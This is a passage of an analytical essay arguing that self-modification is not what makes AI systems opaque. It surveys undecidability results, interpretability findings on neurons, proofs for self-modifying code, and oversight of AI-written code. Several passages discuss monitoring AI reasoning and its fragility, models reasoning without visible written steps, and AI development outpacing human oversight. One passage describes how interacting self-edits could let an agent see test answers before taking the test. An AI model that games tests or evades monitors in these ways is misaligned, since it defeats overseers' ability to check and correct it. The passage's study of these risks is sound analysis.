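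The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on the machine having unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. A checker with enough memory could in principle determine which, but a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, so the checker might never finish. For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

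Arguments from Rice's theorem have a separate weakness, which is that the theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that many of the properties people care about also depend on how the program computes it. People would have been less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even if the answers were the same. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that include a time limit, because any program that meets the limit can be padded with useless steps until it gives the same answers too slowly.

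Fox makes a similar point about containment. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its output would match that of a safe program, but somebody watching its memory could have copied the secret. Fox concludes that the theorem leaves open whether anyone can decide which machines are contained or intelligent. Properties that the theorem does not cover may still be undecidable, and Fox expects that containment is. The result about harm from Alfonseca and colleagues stands on their definition, in which only the output matters.

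A weaker version of their conclusion survives these objections. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that the limits on verification do not make every restricted system hard to check, but maintains that they count against a general procedure for certifying that an AI will behave as intended in any situation. Many verification problems that are solvable in principle also take too long to solve in practice. CSER also accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

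None of this depends on self-modification. The harmful program in the proof runs T and then carries out an instruction, without changing its own text. D, the program that defeats H, reads a copy of its own text but doesn't alter it. If these theorems showed that designers cannot know a general AI, they would show the same about any web browser that can run scripts, and a ban on self-modifying code would make no difference.

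### Too large to explain

The last argument appeals to size and complexity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and in terms people can understand. The reasoning can be put like this:

1. A completely accurate explanation of some decisions would have to include nearly everything that contributed to them.
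2. In a large system, this is more than any person can take in.
3. A shorter explanation leaves something out, so it is not completely accurate.
4. So for those decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and understandable.

The first two steps are plausible for large neural networks. At one weight per second, a person would need about 3,200 years to read 100 billion weights, and would still not understand the network. The Blog of the APA adds that the logic of such a system lies mostly in its trained layers, not in the code that runs them. It quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says many users report that these systems work well but don't know why. Pearl adds that when a system fails, they don't know whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the world.

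This argument's weak point is its demand for complete accuracy, which hardly any useful explanation meets. An engineer can explain why a tyre burst on a hot day in terms of pressure and temperature, without tracking molecules of air. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, in which nobody could recognise properties such as temperature or turbulence. A complete record would therefore not amount to understanding, and people understand many things without one.

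This objection works only if a good short description exists. Gases have one, but a particular neural network may not. Humphreys notes that some simulations produce patterns for which people must invent new concepts, and that nobody could have found these patterns without running the simulation. Researchers will need experiments to learn whether they can find such descriptions for trained networks, because the argument from size cannot settle this.

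The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued, according to the Blog of the APA, that opacity is not a problem in itself if a system does its job. A hospital might reasonably use a diagnostic program that nobody can explain if it has proved reliable on patients like the hospital's. But a record of success is weaker evidence when conditions change, and a general system would constantly face new conditions.

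A team can understand a program that is too large for one person to understand. Nobody has read every line of a large operating system, but different engineers know different parts. Humphreys thinks this division of labour does not solve the problem for simulations, because even a group cannot follow the computation. It may not help much with a neural network either, unless the network has parts that people can study separately.

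### What the arguments depend on

One can test what each argument depends on by imagining a system whose code never changes and asking whether the argument still applies.

| Argument | What it depends on | What it supports | Still applies if the code never changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's ignorant teacher | Learning | A teacher may not know what goes on inside | Yes |
| Wiener on timing | Speed, and in his main example learning | People may understand too late | Yes |
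| Drift | Self-modification | Nobody may have read the current program | No |
| Undecidability | Universality, the ability to run any program | No single method can check every program | Yes |
| Complexity | Size | Some decisions may have no explanation that is both exact and understandable | Yes |

Premise 4 is false if learning counts as self-modification, as Graham's spam filter shows. A defender of the premise therefore can't use that loose definition to make Turing's and Wiener's arguments relevant again.

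The argument from drift would be better combined with one of the other arguments. Designers choose only the first version of a program that rewrites itself. If it can make any change, they may end up with an arbitrary program, which would greatly weaken CSER's reply that designers study a particular program they chose. They can regain control by accepting only rewrites that pass a check they trust, as the Gödel machine does with proofs. When the check concerns what the program computes, Rice's theorem implies that a check that always gives an answer and never passes a bad rewrite must reject some good ones, which slows improvement.

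Through drift, a short program that its designers understand might also rewrite itself into one too large for anyone to follow. This is probably the strongest form of premise 4. But the resulting program would be just as hard to understand if a thousand engineers had written it, or if a fixed training procedure had produced it.

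## Whether self-modification is what makes a system opaque

Some fixed programs are readable to the people responsible for them and others are opaque, and the same is true of self-modifying programs, so self-modification is not what makes a program opaque.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A payroll program | A frozen language model |
| Self-modifying | An agent that stores its edits as text | A network that rewrites its own weights |

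Self-modification and opacity don't imply each other, which refutes premise 4 as it stands. The examples don't refute the weaker claim that self-modification makes opacity more likely or more severe. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Judging the weaker claim requires looking at what makes each system easy or hard to read.

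The payroll program is easy to understand because people wrote each rule for a reason they can state. If an employee works 45 hours at $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, the program calculates 40 × 20 + 5 × 30 = $950. An accountant can check this on paper.

### How much of a frozen model people can read

A frozen language model is opaque even though it doesn't change, because nobody chose its billions of weights one by one for reasons they could state. Training changed those weights, but if that counted as self-modification, a ban on self-modification would also ban training neural networks.

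Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. One approach is to study a network's simple units, called neurons, one at a time and find out what makes each one fire, or give a strong signal. This long seemed hopeless because many neurons responded to unrelated things. A famous one in the image network InceptionV1 fired for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

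In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He thinks the famous neuron detects pointed shapes. The neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

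In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his preliminary estimates that nearly 90% of these signals have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

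Cammarata's result for InceptionV1 bears more directly on premise 4. He had originally found almost no readable neurons in the network's last layer. In a later version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neither version rewrites itself, so self-modification doesn't explain the difference.

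In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. They silenced the weakest 92.2% of the signals from those neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Another model, given only a neuron's description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But this test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is presumably easier than distinguishing them from similar passages that don't activate it.

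A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its output with signals predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what a neuron does when it fires strongly.

One reply comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post that reports measurements on 23 open models. When each model's error was allowed to rise by at most 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone trying to follow a single prediction in the larger model would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each one were clear.

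Researchers could also know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete understanding. He gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Nanda also thinks Cammarata's standard for saying that a neuron has a single meaning is too loose.

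Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

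Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activity, using a method called natural language autoencoders. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, though its researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A fluent translation can still omit or misstate something important.

Lindsey also gives a reason to think some models are becoming harder to follow. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing this. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these models' weights stay fixed in use, as is normal, a new model can be more opaque than an old one without either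 modifying itself.

### Proving what self-modifying code will do

Programmers can sometimes know exactly what a self-modifying program will do, because they can prove it. The usual method, Hoare logic, uses statements of the form

{P} c {Q}

This means that if P is true when the code c starts, Q is true when it finishes. For instance, if P is "x is 3" and c is "add 1 to x", Q could be "x is 4". Proofs of this kind normally assume that the code doesn't change while it runs.

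In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped that assumption. They treated instructions as ordinary data in memory, so P and Q can also describe the code. Their method allows several versions of a block of code at the same address, as Myreen (2010) explains in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*. The proof has to show that one of the permitted versions is there whenever the program starts to run that block.

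Cook and Reckhow's five-instruction program, which fetches a number by overwriting one of its own instructions, shows how such a proof can work. In the original example, register 20 held 7. Suppose instead that it holds any number n, and that register n holds v.

1. At the start, the program is in registers 100 to 109. The number in register 109 doesn't matter, because the program will overwrite it.
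2. The first two instructions put n in the accumulator.
3. The third writes n into register 109, so the last instruction becomes "ADD n".
4. The fourth sets the accumulator to 0.
5. The last instruction adds the contents of register n, so the program finishes with v in the accumulator.

The proof covers values of n that nobody has tried, but not n = 109, because the program then overwrites the number it was supposed to fetch. Cai and colleagues used separation logic, which helps catch such cases. It extends Hoare logic by tracking which parts of memory don't overlap.

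They checked their proofs by computer and applied the method to realistic machine languages, but Myreen notes that their examples were small. Their proofs also guaranteed only that a program gives the right result if it finishes, not that it finishes. Their model of the processor left out the instruction cache, a fast store of instructions that can be out of date after a program overwrites its own code.

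Myreen's own proof included the cache and covered a complete just-in-time compiler for a language with eight instructions. It shows that for any program in that language that runs successfully to its stop instruction, the processor code the compiler writes produces the same result. In one version, the compiler translates the whole program before running it. In the other, it translates each part only when needed, and the new code can call the compiler, which may then alter the code that called it.

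Myreen needed 1,231 lines of proof for the first version of the compiler and 2,550 for the second. This is a small piece of evidence that self-modification makes a program harder to understand, though the second compiler also does more. The extra work was manageable because Myreen knew in advance how each instruction should be translated. An agent looking for better ways to solve unfamiliar problems has no such specification of what its next edit should do.

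### What a record of edits reveals

Agents that edit their own scaffolds are also partly readable, because they store their code as text and keep earlier versions. A person can see which lines changed between any version and its parent, and compare the test results before and after the change. Researchers could find shortcuts by reading the code of the scaffolds that Ding and colleagues examined.

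Such a record also makes it easier to find which edit caused a fault. Suppose the latest of 80 successive versions deletes files that it should keep, and the first does not. An engineer can test version 40, then version 20 or 60, and keep halving the range. If every version after the faulty edit has the same problem, about seven tests are enough to find the edit. This method can't trace how a person picked up a bad habit, because nobody has earlier copies of that person's brain to test.

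The record is less useful if it is too long to read. Edits can also interact. One edit might make an agent save the results of its practice tests in a folder, and a later one might make it read everything in that folder before it starts work. Each edit looks sensible, but together they could let the agent see the answers to a test it hasn't taken yet. With 200 edits there are 19,900 pairs to check, and some problems appear only when three or more edits combine.

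A more basic limit is that a language model with unreadable weights both proposes the edits and does most of the agent's work. The text of an edit shows what changed, but the model's explanation of why it made the change may be incomplete or wrong. An engineer can understand every word of a new instruction to "check the answer carefully" without knowing how the model will respond to it. Being able to read the edits is therefore not enough to understand the agent's behaviour as a whole. Myreen's compiler is a clearer example of a system that modifies its code and remains readable.

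### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's self-modifying network is an example of the remaining combination. It is tiny by modern standards but still hard to read. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 3,200 weights because it also produces the signals that control its own changes. The weights can change at each of the 1,000 steps in a run, so a complete record of one layer's weights during a run would contain 3.2 million numbers.

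In one experiment, a network chose between two levers, only one of which gave a reward, and the rewarding lever switched at random intervals. When the network received its latest reward as an input, it learned to change levers. The rule for when to change emerged from the network's changes to itself and the selection of versions that received more reward, and was not written by an engineer.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that when a system learns its learning algorithm, the learning becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases from the data. Graham knew that his spam filter favoured legitimate mail because he had programmed it to double the counts from legitimate mail. A filter that had developed its own way of learning might favour mail in one language, and the cause could be spread across thousands of weights.

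This is a good reason to worry about learned learning algorithms, but an algorithm can cause the problem without rewriting any weights. The networks that Hochreiter and colleagues trained also learned by methods that nobody had written, even though their weights were fixed once training ended. Researchers could recognise parts of those methods, such as the four-neuron code for Boolean functions, but only by studying the networks' activity.

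If someone copied a self-modifying network's current weights into a network that cannot change, the copy would still be hard to read, so self-modification cannot be the whole explanation for its opacity. Self-modification does add the problem that a description of the network may soon be out of date.

This matters most to people who inspect systems. Suppose an audit of a network takes 30 days and the network updates its weights once a week. By the time the inspectors finish, the network will have changed four times since they copied it. Even if they understood the copy perfectly, someone still has to show that their conclusions apply to the current version.

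Developers could hold back each update until somebody has checked it. They already decide when to release an ordinary new model, but a system that continually modifies itself needs an extra mechanism to delay its updates.

A long series of changes also requires great confidence in each one. If each change independently has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, the chance that 1,000 changes are all harmless is only about 37%. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* discusses a similar argument but is mostly sceptical of it, on the grounds that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs and human values would itself weigh reliability against speed when designing a successor. That seems right, but it doesn't help people who cannot tell whether the AI has those values, and opacity is one reason they might be unable to.

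### Code that AI writes for its developers

AI companies already depend on a great deal of AI-written code. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

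If an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines. An experienced programmer could need several days to read that much carefully, and by then several more days' worth would have been written. Claude can write all of it with its weights fixed, so code can accumulate faster than a programmer can read it without any self-modification.

The 90% figure shows who writes the code, but not how well engineers understand it. They might study each change as they would a junior colleague's work, or approve most changes once the tests pass. One could measure their understanding by planting faults in both AI-written and human-written code and comparing how quickly the responsible engineers find them. One could also ask them to predict what a proposed change will do before they run it.

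Either result is plausible. Claude writes in ordinary programming languages, and an engineer can ask it to explain a passage or simplify it. But writing a program forces its author to think about why each part is there, and someone who only approves the finished code can skip much of that thinking.

Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research will produce too much information, too fast, for people to oversee. Using AI to monitor other models' written reasoning might help, but Lermen considers such monitors fragile and thinks they may not work on future systems. This concern about oversight is close to Wiener's argument that understanding can come too late. It would apply even if every line of code were clear and every model were frozen.

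According to the Russian-language *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026), Dario Amodei considers it dangerous to let models build their successors without limits when people neither take part nor fully understand what is happening. He wants companies to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to speed up work on later flagship models. Anthropic is so far willing to try only a two-week delay.

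Andrew Yoon of the organisation CivAI called both measures too weak to prevent a sharp acceleration. The delays would give people time to study a new model, but whether they learn enough depends on their tools. A 90-day delay is useful if an audit takes 60 days, but not if nobody knows how to carry one out.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, suggest that developers aim to build AI that is good at working with human researchers, from the first idea to the experiments, rather than AI that improves itself alone. This would give people more chances to notice what they don't understand. But they could still approve experiments they cannot follow, especially if the AI works much faster than they do.

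### A known algorithm that does not improve itself

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a way to avoid both self-modification and opacity. Developers would build a powerful AI from algorithms people understand and not let it modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from a very large computer cluster. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve. If this worked, several safety problems would become much simpler, including how to limit dangerous abilities.

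Developers who prevent a system from improving itself would give up any abilities it could have gained that way. Arbital leaves open whether such a system could reach a decisive level of ability before its competitors. If self-improvement brings large gains early on, developers might not realistically be able to coordinate well enough to hold back. If the gains are small or come late, a well-funded organisation might not lose much by doing so.

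A ban on self-modification might also fail to keep the system's thinking within known algorithms. People cannot redesign their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic better. An AI could similarly build an external tool to think differently without changing its own code. Developers would need to detect this or give the system no reason to do it, so they would still need to understand its goals.

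A commenter on the page saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems that design other AI systems. Better design tools could leave people with more or less understanding, depending on the tools. The commenter also argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, using them to design the next year's does not make control much harder. The problem would be AI that is very good at designing AI but much worse at helping people control it.

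The reply was that this is to be expected. Eurisko, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to Lenat. The commenter doubted that AI would be no help at all with control, but accepted a possible reason why it might help less there than with capability. A computer can often test whether a new design is more capable, but testing whether it does what people want may require asking a person, which is slow and expensive.

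Another commenter asked about an agent that starts with one set of features for describing its data, then finds better ones and trains itself on them. The agent doesn't rewrite its code in the classic sense, but after a while it no longer represents the world in the terms its designers gave it. The page's definition doesn't make clear whether this agent qualifies.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty. In the exchange, the defender of the proposal said that a network under gradient descent can count as "improving itself" without changing so much that people no longer understand the algorithm. The defender also assumed that people could read the AI's internal representations well enough to monitor its thoughts. Engineers know the algorithm that trains a language model and the arithmetic that runs it, and they can freeze its weights. But they still cannot read most of what it has learned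 reliably enough to depend on that reading for safety, so a developer who adopted the proposal today could keep the algorithm fixed but could not yet monitor the AI's thoughts as the defender assumed.
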